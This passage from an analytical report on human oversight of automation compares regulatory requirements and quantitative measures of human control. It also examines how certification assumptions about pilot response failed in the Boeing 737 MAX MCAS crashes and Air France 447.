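Suppose the machine in EASA's descent example leaves the airbrakes out as the pilot levels off at 250 knots. The aircraft loses two knots each second, so the pilot has 20 seconds to correct the problem before the aircraft slows to 210 knots. The machine takes three seconds to release and retract the airbrakes after an override, so the pilot has 17 seconds to notice the problem and override the machine.

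An inspector applying Article 14 could confirm that the override works and that the manual explains it. Engineers following ISO/IEC TS 8200 could measure the three seconds the machine needs. EASA's HF-04 and EXP-19 give the assessor a reason to ask whether the pilot gets the necessary information soon enough. To answer, the applicant would have to work out the 17 seconds itself, then find out how many pilots can act within that time.

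| Text | Must intervention be possible? | Does it call for evidence from users? | Deadline or pass rate for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Issue 02, HF-04 and EXP-19 | Yes, in time | Not specifically | None |
| EASA Issue 02, HF-26 and HF-27 | Not their subject | Yes, on design-related errors and on whether user and machine have the same picture | None |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | Not specifically | None |
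| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Yes, including the transfer of control | Validation of controllability, with no set sample of users | None |

None of these texts specifically requires evidence that representative users intervene correctly before a deadline. EASA only suggests user trials as a way to meet objectives HF-26 and HF-27. The FDA's guidance on medical devices is more demanding in this respect because it calls for representative users to perform every critical task, but it also sets no pass rate.

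A law that covers both recruitment software and surgical equipment can reasonably omit a single deadline, since a recruiter may have days to correct a bad recommendation. But the law could still require each provider to state the time available and show that its users can act within it. EASA could go further for flight decks, where the aircraft's speed and height often determine the deadline.

In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA acknowledged that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It also wrote that its themes, which include AI assurance and human oversight, are most useful when "considered together, rather than as separate checklists". On safety, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants whether their validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions. On the human role, it suggests asking how the applicant has addressed alerts, override and training,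 and whether the expected role is realistic. An authority could connect the two by also requiring validation evidence for the human role, under the same abnormal conditions that the applicant used to test the machine.

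## Numerical measures of a person's control

To set a numerical standard for human oversight, an authority would first need a quantity to measure. Workload ratings and awareness questions each cover part of a person's control, but neither gives a value for Shneiderman's vertical axis. Researchers in engineering, robotics and philosophy have proposed other measures. The FAA, EASA and FDA guidance on testing operators does not call for any of them, nor do ISO 26262 or the UN car regulations, so an applicant who wanted to use one would have to persuade the authority to accept it.

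### A person's share of the outcome

Two industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University developed the measure with the fullest mathematical definition. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's *causal responsibility* as the share of the outcome that the automation does not determine:

Responsibility = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

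Z is the action that the person and machine finally take. Y is everything the automation contributes, including its sensor readings, its analysis and the action it recommends. H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty calculated as −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where each *p* is the probability of one possible result. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and a certain event has an entropy of 0. H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the action, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the automation's contribution is known. The score runs from 0, when the automation fully determines the action, to 1, when knowing the automation's contribution does not help to predict the action.

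Suppose software advises a doctor either to treat a patient or to wait, giving each recommendation half the time. The doctor makes the final decision and is equally likely to reject either recommendation. Treating and waiting are then equally likely overall, so H(Z) is 1. If the doctor rejects the advice 5% of the time, H(Z|Y) is −(0.05 log₂ 0.05 + 0.95 log₂ 0.95), or about 0.29.

| How the doctor decides | Responsibility score |
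|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 0 |
| Departs from it 5% of the time | 0.29 |
| Departs from it 30% of the time | 0.88 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 |

To calculate a score for a real system, an analyst needs to know how often each combination of machine output and final action occurs. These frequencies could come from the known properties of the system or from long records of its use. They also have to be stable, so learning, fatigue or a software update can make an old score wrong.

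Douer and Meyer first applied the measure to a hypothetical weapon that identifies targets and leaves the final decision on each attack to a person. They assumed that the person makes the best use of the machine's advice and wants the same results as its designers. In their calculations, the person's score fell below 0.2 once the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the person at telling targets from other objects. The person still had full authority over every attack but rarely had a good reason to overrule the machine's advice.

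The score was the same whether an attack needed the person's approval or went ahead unless the person stopped it. Sheridan and Verplank put these arrangements at levels 5 and 6 of automation. The model scores them equally because it leaves out time. A person who needs ten seconds to decide may have enough time under the first arrangement but be too late to stop the attack under the second.

### Influence without competence

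The coin-tosser's perfect score shows that this measure should not be read as a grade for the person. Suppose the software in the medical example is right 90% of the time. Two doctors who each depart from it in 5% of cases both score 0.29, whether or not their departures are correct. If one departs only when the software is wrong and the other only when it is right, the first makes the right decision 95% of the time and the second 85%.

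The result is stranger if an assessor looks only at cases in which the software is wrong. A doctor who corrects every mistake scores 0, because always doing the opposite of what the software recommends makes the doctor's action perfectly predictable. A doctor who corrects none of the mistakes also scores 0, while one who corrects half of them at random scores 1.

The measure is also less informative when failures are rare. If the software were wrong only once in 10,000 cases, a doctor who caught every mistake and otherwise followed its advice would score about 0.0015. Operator credit assumes this kind of supervision, yet the score is almost the same as it would be with no supervision at all.

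*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) presents a framework for human oversight in which the ability to intervene depends on both understanding and causal influence. The responsibility score measures only causal influence.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) added two scores for a single past decision. The first compares how much the person's own information and the machine's information contributed to the person's understanding of the situation. The second rates how reasonable the chosen action was, given what the person could know at the time. It equals e^(*U* − *U*\*), where *U* is the expected value of the chosen action and *U*\* is the expected value of the best one. The best action scores 1, and an action worth one unit less scores about 0.37.

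The reasonableness score requires much more information than the original measure. An investigator has to reconstruct what the person knew and put a value on every possible result. The score also depends on the units used for those values. If the investigator multiplied all the values by ten, the score of 0.37 would fall to about 0.00005, even though the decision was the same.

Even a well-chosen scale can give a high score to a reasonable action that is wrong. Crew E in the autothrottle trial trusted a misleading display, so its choice might deserve a high score even though the aircraft stalled. The score could help an investigator avoid blaming the pilot unfairly, but it would not be evidence that the pilot had control.

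### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

The calculated score assumes that people use automation as well as possible. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer compared this score with how people behaved and how much they thought they had contributed.

In the first experiment, 60 students played factory inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be taller than intact ones, though the heights overlapped. A red or green square showed how the machine had classified the item, and the student then accepted or rejected it. For half the students, the heights overlapped so much that a student could correctly classify only about 69% of items by eye. The other students could classify about 87%. Every student inspected 100 items with a machine that was right 69% of the time and 100 with a machine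 that was right 87% of the time.

The researchers calculated the measured score by applying the entropy formula to the students' actual choices. For the felt score, students rated statements about their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's accuracy alone | Machine's accuracy | Calculated score | Measured score | Felt score (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 0.69 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
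| 69% | 87% | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.9 |

The largest discrepancy is in the second row. The less accurate students should nearly always have followed the better machine, but they overestimated their own ability and overruled it too often. Even with its help, they were less accurate than the machine would have been alone. An assessor looking for a high human-control score would have preferred their behaviour to the behaviour that produced better results.

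A second experiment, with 30 students who were all in the less accurate condition, produced almost the same discrepancy between the measured score (0.43) and the calculated score (0.12). It also included a machine that was just as good at telling the items apart but had a much lower threshold for calling one defective. That machine caught nearly every defect but also rejected 65% of the intact items. The calculated score rose to 0.73 because the students had good reason to overrule the machine, and the measured score rose to 0.85.

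Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the correlation was 0.98 between the calculated and measured averages and 0.94 between the measured and felt averages. These high correlations are based on only six averages, and they can hide a large error such as the one in the second row. The students also had 30 seconds for each item, and 40% of the items were defective. The experiments are good evidence that the formula describes how people share a simple, repeated decision with a machine, but very little evidence about a pilot who has 17 seconds to notice the first failure in years.

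People who were not involved may judge responsibility quite differently. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines a dairy where 30 sensors signal when milk tanks are empty. The operator then presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and signals that a tank is empty when it still contains milk.

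An alert is correct about 99.975% of the time. Checking a tank that is empty costs about 750 shekels in lost production, and flushing a tank that still contains milk costs about 5,040. Even when the operator suspects a false alert, the tank is so likely to be empty that flushing has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for checking. The best policy is therefore to always follow the alert, which gives the operator a responsibility score of 0.

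The researchers described a case of ruined milk to five people at the dairy. A control-room operator thought the worker in the story had acted mostly correctly and had little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the worker fully responsible, and the quality manager, finance chief and a production worker largely agreed with the supervisor. Five interviews can't establish how common this disagreement is, but the case shows how a company can give someone a duty to supervise that they would almost never have good reason to exercise.

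How much choice people have may also affect how responsible they feel. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had one. Such ratings could help a certifier judge whether operators take their role seriously. But they would be weak evidence of control, because the less accurate students in the factory task also felt they were contributing little, even though they were overruling a better machine.

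### Neglect time and interaction effort

Robotics researchers approached control through the operator's attention, mainly because they wanted one person to run several robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its *neglect time*, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. *Interaction effort* is the attention the robot then needs before someone can leave it alone again, most simply expressed as a length of time.

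Each drone in the earlier example of remote oversight needed two minutes of attention every half hour, so its neglect time is 28 minutes and its interaction effort is two minutes. Dividing the effort by the 30-minute cycle gives the *attention demand*, about 7%. The other 93% is the operator's free time. The *fan-out*, the number of drones that one person could handle, is 30 ÷ 2 = 15.

A fan-out of 15 would leave the operator no spare time. It would work only if each drone needed help just as the operator finished with the previous one. Random alerts often overlapped even with ten drones, so the formula gives only an upper limit, and a safe number could be much lower.

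Fan-out also combines the two properties that a certifier wants to separate. If engineers improve the drones so that the neglect time doubles to 56 minutes, the fan-out rises to 29. It rises to the same value if they instead improve the controls so that each alert takes one minute. Because fan-out does not show whether the machine improved or the operator's job became easier, an assessor should ask for the neglect time and the time per alert instead of relying on it.

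These times are hard to measure. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*, gave operators a second task to see how well the robot worked without the operator's attention. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, calculated interaction effort from other measurements, which avoids guessing when an operator is thinking about a particular robot. For example, if one person can keep five robots busy and each stays active for ten minutes per cycle, the effort is two minutes per robot.

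These times are useful for deciding how many machines to give one person, but they do not show how quickly that person must intervene. A drone may fly for 28 minutes on average before it needs help, and then need it within ten seconds. An operator who takes two minutes to resolve each alert, as assumed in the calculation, could therefore lose the drone every time.

*Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* (Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, 2006) proposed a set of measures for standardisation. Common definitions would let laboratories compare their results, but an authority would still have to decide what value was good enough for each job.

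### The three axes of ALFUS

Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) is a framework from a working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It rates an unmanned system on three axes: task complexity, environmental complexity, and independence from a human operator. Assessors need a description of the task and environment, and a record of how much the system relies on its operator.

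The first two axes add information that a simple scale of automation leaves out. One underwater robot might inspect a swimming pool wall without help, while another searches a wreck in strong currents and asks for instructions every hour. A scale based only on independence would rank the pool robot higher, though the wreck robot does a much harder job.

ALFUS is less helpful for measuring human control because its third axis measures how much the machine needs a person. A drone that never needs help and immediately obeys a stop command could get the same independence rating as a drone with no stop command. A higher rating means less human involvement, as on the old single scale that Shneiderman criticised.

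Gyagenda and Roth (2023), in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, also object that ALFUS does not specify how to characterise tasks and environments, and that its metrics lack a clear quantitative meaning. They describe a comparison in which researchers used ten frameworks, including ALFUS, to classify six unmanned aircraft. Four of the frameworks could classify all six, and only one did so without ambiguity. That framework still did not distinguish aircraft with unsupervised functions from those with supervised functions or those that a person flew remotely, which an assessor of human control would need to do first.

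### Tracking and tracing

The phrase *meaningful human control* became prominent in the debate about autonomous weapons, where governments promised to keep people involved but disagreed about what this meant. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) found two kinds of control in US policy on weapons and vehicles. Direct control includes a person's ability to override a machine's decision. Indirect control is the trust people can have in the machine's performance. An assessor who accepted indirect control as human control would be treating evidence about the machine as evidence about the operator.

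In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, state them for AI systems:

- Under the *tracking* condition, the system made up of people and machines must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.
- Under the *tracing* condition, someone who designs or uses the system must have a proper moral and technical understanding of it, and its behaviour and possible effects must be traceable to that understanding.

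If a driver sets a car's speed and the car holds that speed past a school an hour later, it may fail the tracking condition because it does not respond to a good reason to slow down. It may also fail the tracing condition if nobody involved understood what it would do there.

The understanding that the tracing condition requires can belong to a designer instead of the driver. Ford's engineers' knowledge of the 65 mph limit in the Mustang Mach-E's cruise control might count towards the condition, but it would not help a driver who was unaware of the limit. An assessor who needs evidence that somebody can intervene during a journey has to assess the person in the car separately.

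Neither condition includes a numerical measure. To make tracking easier to assess, researchers have divided a driver's reasons into moral, strategic, tactical and operational categories. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a study of Tesla users, gives the examples of obeying traffic rules, going home, overtaking and steering, respectively. Engineers could compare the car's behaviour with each kind of reason. For instance, if the driver wants a smooth lane change, engineers could measure the car's sideways acceleration and ask the driver whether the lane change felt smooth. Other researchers have used these categories in a mathematical formulation for controlling a vehicle. Someone must still decide whose reasons count and what to do when they conflict, as when a driver wants to overtake and an oncoming motorcyclist would prefer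 the car to stay in its lane.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*, tried to score drivers' experience directly. In their simulator, 24 people overtook slower traffic on a country road while the automation controlled the speed and helped with the steering. On every automated drive, it failed to detect a motorcyclist and, without alerting the driver, steered towards a collision that the driver had to prevent.

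The drivers tried two ways of sharing the steering. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and automation could both turn the wheel at once, and each could sense the other's force. In *traded control*, the automation stopped steering when the driver applied more than a small force, and gradually resumed after the driver had stopped doing so for a second. After each drive, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including whether they had enough control, understood the car and felt responsible. The researchers also recorded the forces on the wheel.

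Drivers tended to feel less understood by the car when their steering conflicted more with the automation's. In comments afterwards, they said that a car that resisted their steering reduced their sense of control, while gentle guidance in the direction they wanted improved it. The link between steering conflict and feeling understood is useful to designers because they can measure the conflict continuously, without stopping to ask the driver questions.

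The scores are limited evidence of control. George and colleagues call their results preliminary, partly because the participants were all between 23 and 36 and came from one university community. The participants also had little chance to become complacent, because the researchers had warned them that the automation might fail, and it failed eight times in about 14 minutes of driving. The ratings record whether people felt in control, which does not show that they were. In Victor's test-track study, some drivers were calmly watching an obstacle when they hit it.

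Other researchers have set out conditions for a good overseer rather than a scale. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an account that requires causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The first two correspond roughly to authority and awareness. The other two matter because a capable person may be exhausted or want the wrong thing. The account treats all four as necessary, so an assessor using it could not let a high knowledge score make up for a disconnected stop button.

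### A score for the machine alone

Gyagenda and Roth's own measure, for machines that work without human help, covers whether a machine has every capability its task requires, how reliably it performs each one and how quickly it responds. For reliability, they divide the largest acceptable variance in the machine's errors by the actual variance. If the actual variance is too large, the score is zero.

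Suppose a regulator limits the standard deviation of an automated car's position in its lane to 20 cm, which is a variance of 400 cm². A car with a standard deviation of 10 cm has a variance of 100 cm² and scores 4, which is 400 divided by 100. A car at exactly 20 cm scores 1, and one at 21 cm exceeds the limit and scores 0.

Unlike the human-control scores, this formula includes the required performance, which a certifier would want. A serious weakness is that variance ignores a constant error, so a car that always drove half a metre too far to the left could get an excellent score. The regulator would need a separate limit on the average position.

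Gyagenda and Roth wanted a measure that developers could not easily manipulate. They criticise the disengagement rate that California's Department of Motor Vehicles devised for test vehicles, which counts how often automated driving stops and a person takes over. A company can improve its rate by testing on easier roads or in better weather. The rate also depends on the safety driver, since a cautious driver who takes over early makes the car look worse than an inattentive one who lets the car continue.

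Engineers can calculate the reliability score without any information about a driver, but the measures of human control depend on information about the machine. The same formula could be applied to a pilot by dividing the time available for a response by the time the pilot takes. In the earlier airbrake example, a pilot who used 8.5 of the available 17 seconds would score 2, but the 17 seconds depend on the behaviour of the aircraft and its automation. An assessor can therefore complete this part of the machine's file without information about the operator, but needs information from that file to interpret the operator's result.

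The table applies the same distinction to the other measures.

| Measure | Data needed | Part of human control it captures | Can an assessor obtain it without knowing how the automation behaves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility score | How often each machine output leads to each action | Authority, as far as the person uses it | No |
| Reasonableness score | What the person could know and the value of each result | Part of skill, namely judgement | No, because the machine supplies some of the information |
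| Neglect time | The machine's performance while nobody attends to it | Time, but only how long the person can attend to something else | No |
| Interaction effort | How much attention each intervention takes | Time and skill | No, because it depends on what the machine needs |
| ALFUS independence axis | How much the machine relies on an operator | None | No |
| Ratings of meaningful human control | Users' answers after working with the system | Authority and awareness, as the user perceives them | Yes, but the answers apply only to the automation they used |
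| Steering conflict | The forces that the driver and automation apply | Authority, in part | No |
| Machine reliability score | The machine's errors and the acceptable limit | None | No, but it needs no data about a person |

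## How control was lost in systems whose parts had been approved

The Boeing 737 MAX is probably the best-documented case of an aircraft that passed certification on a mistaken assumption about its pilots. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes the automation worked as programmed, and the pilots had switches that could stop it.

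### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) rose above a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. When the angle fell again, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.

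The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly gave a high angle, lowering the nose did not correct the reading, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would start again five seconds after they released them. To end the cycle, they had to use two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. They could then move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand.

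A full activation tilted the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, which took about nine seconds. The pilots' switches moved it at only 0.2 degrees per second with the flaps up, so undoing a full activation took 12.5 seconds. A pilot who held the switch for ten seconds would recover 2 degrees and leave the stabiliser half a degree further nose-down than before. After five such cycles, the accumulated error would equal one full activation.

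Boeing designed the first, much weaker version of MCAS for tight turns at high speed and limited each activation to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, it decided to extend MCAS to low speeds, where improving the aircraft's behaviour near a stall required a larger movement.

### How Boeing rated a failure

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. It based this rating partly on how it expected pilots to respond. They would notice the stabiliser moving, pull back on the control column, and use their trim switches to remove the extra force. If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure, which includes using the cutout switches. After Boeing changed MCAS in 2016, pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator, and the company kept the same rating.

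*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives the assumed pilot response time as four seconds, one for recognition and three for reaction. The report is by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities that examined how the FAA had certified the aircraft. In four seconds, MCAS would move the stabiliser by only 1.08 degrees, which Boeing expected a pilot to handle easily.

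The rating also made the single sensor acceptable, because the rule against single failures applies only to catastrophic outcomes. If the reviewers had refused to count on the pilots to respond correctly, the failure would have been rated catastrophic and Boeing would have had to change the design.

JATR found no studies that supported the FAA's figures for recognition and reaction. The three-second figure dated from a time when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and Bainbridge's argument gives good reason to doubt that crews still do. A NASA study of airline pilots found much longer times, even for events the pilots expected. JATR also cited studies in which general aviation pilots took many seconds or minutes, but those studies are weaker evidence about airline crews.

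Boeing also concluded that several unwanted activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to its trimmed state after each. This would be true if the crew held the switch for 12.5 seconds every time, but it does not account for a crew that releases the switch early to deal with something else.

One part of the assessment rated an MCAS failure as hazardous, a stricter class with a limit of 10⁻⁷. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by 10⁻³ to account for the chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant range of flight conditions, so the system itself could fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴ and still meet the limit. JATR objected that this factor came from guidance on choosing handling tests and that manufacturers did not normally use it in a safety assessment.

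### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing tested the assumed pilot response in an engineering simulator. Its engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and watched the nose drop. The engineers were testing the response to unwanted movement from any cause, so they did not simulate a faulty sensor.

A faulty angle-of-attack sensor can also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It can make the captain's speed and altitude readings differ from the first officer's, and each mismatch triggers an alert. Without these effects, the test pilots had one clear symptom to interpret, while an airline crew would have several, some of which pointed to other checklists. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these alerts would affect the response.

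The House Transportation Committee, which investigated the aircraft's design and certification, found that a Boeing test pilot had already taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator in 2012. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. One slow response does not show how long pilots usually take, but it was a good reason to test more pilots.

JATR also found that the hand-turned trim wheel in the same kind of simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn it in the aircraft. That force increases with speed and with the stabiliser's distance from its trimmed position. A crew practising the whole procedure in the simulator could have found the last step, turning the wheel by hand, much easier than in the aircraft.

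### Why the reviews did not connect the two files

The MAX was legally a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Under the rules for changed products, Boeing had to reassess what it had changed and whatever the changes affected. The rules did not require it to reassess the angle-of-attack sensors, which affected MCAS but were the same as on the previous model and were not affected by MCAS. JATR recommended that the rules also cover the effects of unchanged parts on changed ones.

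Boeing had analyzed combined failures, but for the angle-of-attack system it considered only the worst case, in which one sensor failed completely and the other gave false readings. That case was already catastrophic, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis therefore missed a more likely failure, false readings from a single sensor, which MCAS had made far more dangerous.

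Boeing did not identify MCAS as a system that had to comply with 25.1302, the rule on flight-deck equipment, and nobody designed a human-factors test for it. Boeing also removed the description of MCAS from the draft crew manual in early 2016. The FAA group that decided on pilot training therefore did not know enough about MCAS to judge what pilots needed to learn.

Some FAA staff had heard about MCAS, but the details were scattered across documents and went to different groups. The written safety assessment still described the version of MCAS without the low-speed values. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to a Boeing organisation of about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers. JATR believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It made that judgement after two crashes, but its account of what the FAA had and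 had not received makes the judgement credible.

### Three crews with the same kind of fault

Three crews are known to have faced false sensor readings and repeated MCAS activations. The first was flying the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed.

| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
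| Other signs of trouble | Stick shaker, speed and altitude disagreements | The same | The same, and a master caution |
| Crew's response | Countered several activations, then used the cutout switches | Countered more than 20 activations, the last few only partly | Countered two, used the cutout switches, then apparently reconnected the motor |
| Result | Landed, trimming by hand | 189 deaths | 157 deaths |

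The second Lion Air crew kept the aircraft flying for several minutes. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS, but the evidence does not suggest that they knew why it had stopped. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS started activating again.

The Ethiopian crew had better information because the FAA had ordered a change to the flight manual after the first crash. The revised manual explained the repeated nose-down movements and instructed pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The crew used the switches, but the stabiliser was still well out of position. They had also left the engines at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying very fast. The first officer tried the manual trim wheel and said it wasn't working.

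The crew had correctly cut power to the trim motor, but they apparently could not turn the trim wheel by hand. Two short electric trim movements about 32 seconds before impact suggest that they had reconnected the motor. MCAS activated again five seconds later. JATR recommended that the procedure put more emphasis on using electric trim to restore the stabiliser's position before cutting the power.

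Three crews are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but two failures among them are very hard to reconcile with the safety assessment. If a major failure occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and would be catastrophic unless the pilots corrected it, no more than one crew in 10,000 can fail to do so. At that rate, the chance of two failures among three crews would be about three in 100 million.

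After the first crash, the FAA's analysts made a less optimistic estimate. They assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly, and calculated that an unrepaired fleet would still have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. Even a 1% failure rate was far too high for a fleet of that size. The House committee published the analysis, which, unlike the certification guidance, included a numerical rate of crew error.

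| | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|
| What Boeing showed about the machine | MCAS met the requirements for a failure rated major |
| What Boeing assumed about the person | Pilots would respond within about four seconds and restore the trim after each activation |
| Which interaction nobody tested | Repeated activations from a false sensor, together with its other alerts |

### Disagreements about crews and maintenance

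Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that Indonesia's investigators, the KNKT, listed nine contributing factors and said the crash would not have happened without the factors beyond Boeing's design. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) identified Boeing's assumptions, the reliance on a single sensor and the missing guidance on MCAS. It also found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, and that the crew had communicated poorly and struggled with checklists, as they had in earlier training.

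The previous crew did not record in the aircraft's log that the stick shaker had activated or that they had used the runaway-stabiliser procedure, the two facts that would have most helped the mechanics and the next crew. According to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, the investigators thought Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after the earlier faults, and they found 31 pages missing from that month's maintenance logs.

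The Ethiopian investigation was more contentious. Its final report, published in December 2022, blamed "uncommanded" MCAS inputs (The Jakarta Post, *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report*, 2023). The NTSB objected that the investigators had paid too little attention to crew training and emergency procedures. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, had also asked for a fuller analysis of the crew's performance and found the resulting changes unsatisfactory (BEA, 2023). The NTSB published its own comments because Ethiopia had not included them in the report (NTSB, 2022).

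The Ethiopian investigators thought an electrical fault had caused the sensor's false reading, while the NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. The NTSB also called Ethiopia's finding on missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to airlines four months before the crash.

Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance mattered even more than the design. It is reasonable to examine that performance closely, because the crew could have reduced thrust, which would have slowed the aircraft and made the manual wheel easier to turn, and other crews can learn from that. But these were licensed pilots on a scheduled flight, and the safety assessment assumed that pilots like them would respond correctly. Their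 mistakes are part of the evidence against that assumption. Certification also has to allow for sensor failures caused by birds or bad repairs, since both are ordinary hazards for an airliner.

### The reforms

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for about 20 months. The FAA (2021) reviewed Boeing's changes to MCAS, which now compares two sensors instead of relying on one, and stops working if they disagree by too much. It activates only once for each high-angle event instead of repeatedly, and it can no longer move the stabiliser so far that the pilot cannot hold the nose up with the column. Pilots also have to practise the failure in a simulator. The first three changes reduce how much the design depends on the crew, so they are stronger remedies than the training alone.

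The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in 2019. One was to make Boeing consider every alert that could accompany a failure wherever its safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond immediately, and another was to extend this requirement to other US airliners. The NTSB also asked for validated methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that help crews decide which alert to deal with first. According to an NTSB announcement, its chairman stressed that the recommendations were not an analysis of the accident pilots' actions.

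Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Safety assessments for significant design changes must now account for "realistic pilot response times" and the effects of a failure on the whole aircraft. The Act ordered an expert review of manufacturers' and the FAA's assumptions about pilots, and required the FAA to include airline pilots with different levels of experience in its operational evaluations. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.

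One provision barred the FAA, after a set deadline, from certifying an airliner whose alerting system did not help the crew prioritise their actions. Two later versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, and in December 2022 Congress exempted them but required additional safety features, including another source of angle-of-attack information and a way to silence a false stick shaker. Boeing had argued that different alerts on closely related aircraft could confuse pilots who flew both. That risk is real, but the same argument had helped to keep older alerting on the MAX in the first place.

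The FAA has completed several of the reforms. In 2024 it issued the rule and circular on safety assessments, and a rule requiring aircraft manufacturers to have safety management systems, which are formal processes for finding and controlling risks. The same year, an expert panel set up under the Act reported on Boeing's safety culture and its delegated approval work, and made 53 recommendations.

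The evidence about pilots has changed less. Manufacturers have a clearer duty to justify pilot response times, but no general method for measuring them. The FAA's main circular on testing flight-deck equipment with crews still dates from before the MAX crashes.

### Air France 447

The automation on the MAX kept acting against the pilots, whereas on Air France flight 447 it handed over control and the pilots did not understand what the aircraft was doing. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the speed readings disagreed and disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, as designed.

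The pilots then had full authority over the aircraft. It had been flying steadily at 35,000 feet, and they could have kept roughly the same pitch and thrust until the probes cleared, which took about a minute. Instead, the pilot flying raised the nose. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

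The BEA's final report, published in 2012, explains why the stall warning stopped while the wing was still fully stalled. The warning depended on angle-of-attack sensors, which are unreliable when air moves past them slowly, so the computers rejected their readings whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. This rule screens out meaningless readings at very low speeds, such as when an aircraft is taxiing. But in the stall, the nose was so high and the forward speed so low that the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots in flight.

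When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose above 60 knots and the stall warning came back. Raising the nose could silence it again. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that he should keep the nose up, when he needed to lower it.

The reversal cannot explain how the aircraft stalled, because it came later. Before it, the warning had worked normally and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the crew did not respond effectively. The BEA considered several possible reasons, including stress, little training in manual flying at high altitude, and a flight director that sometimes displayed commands to raise the nose. It is therefore hard to estimate how much the reversal reduced the chance of recovery.

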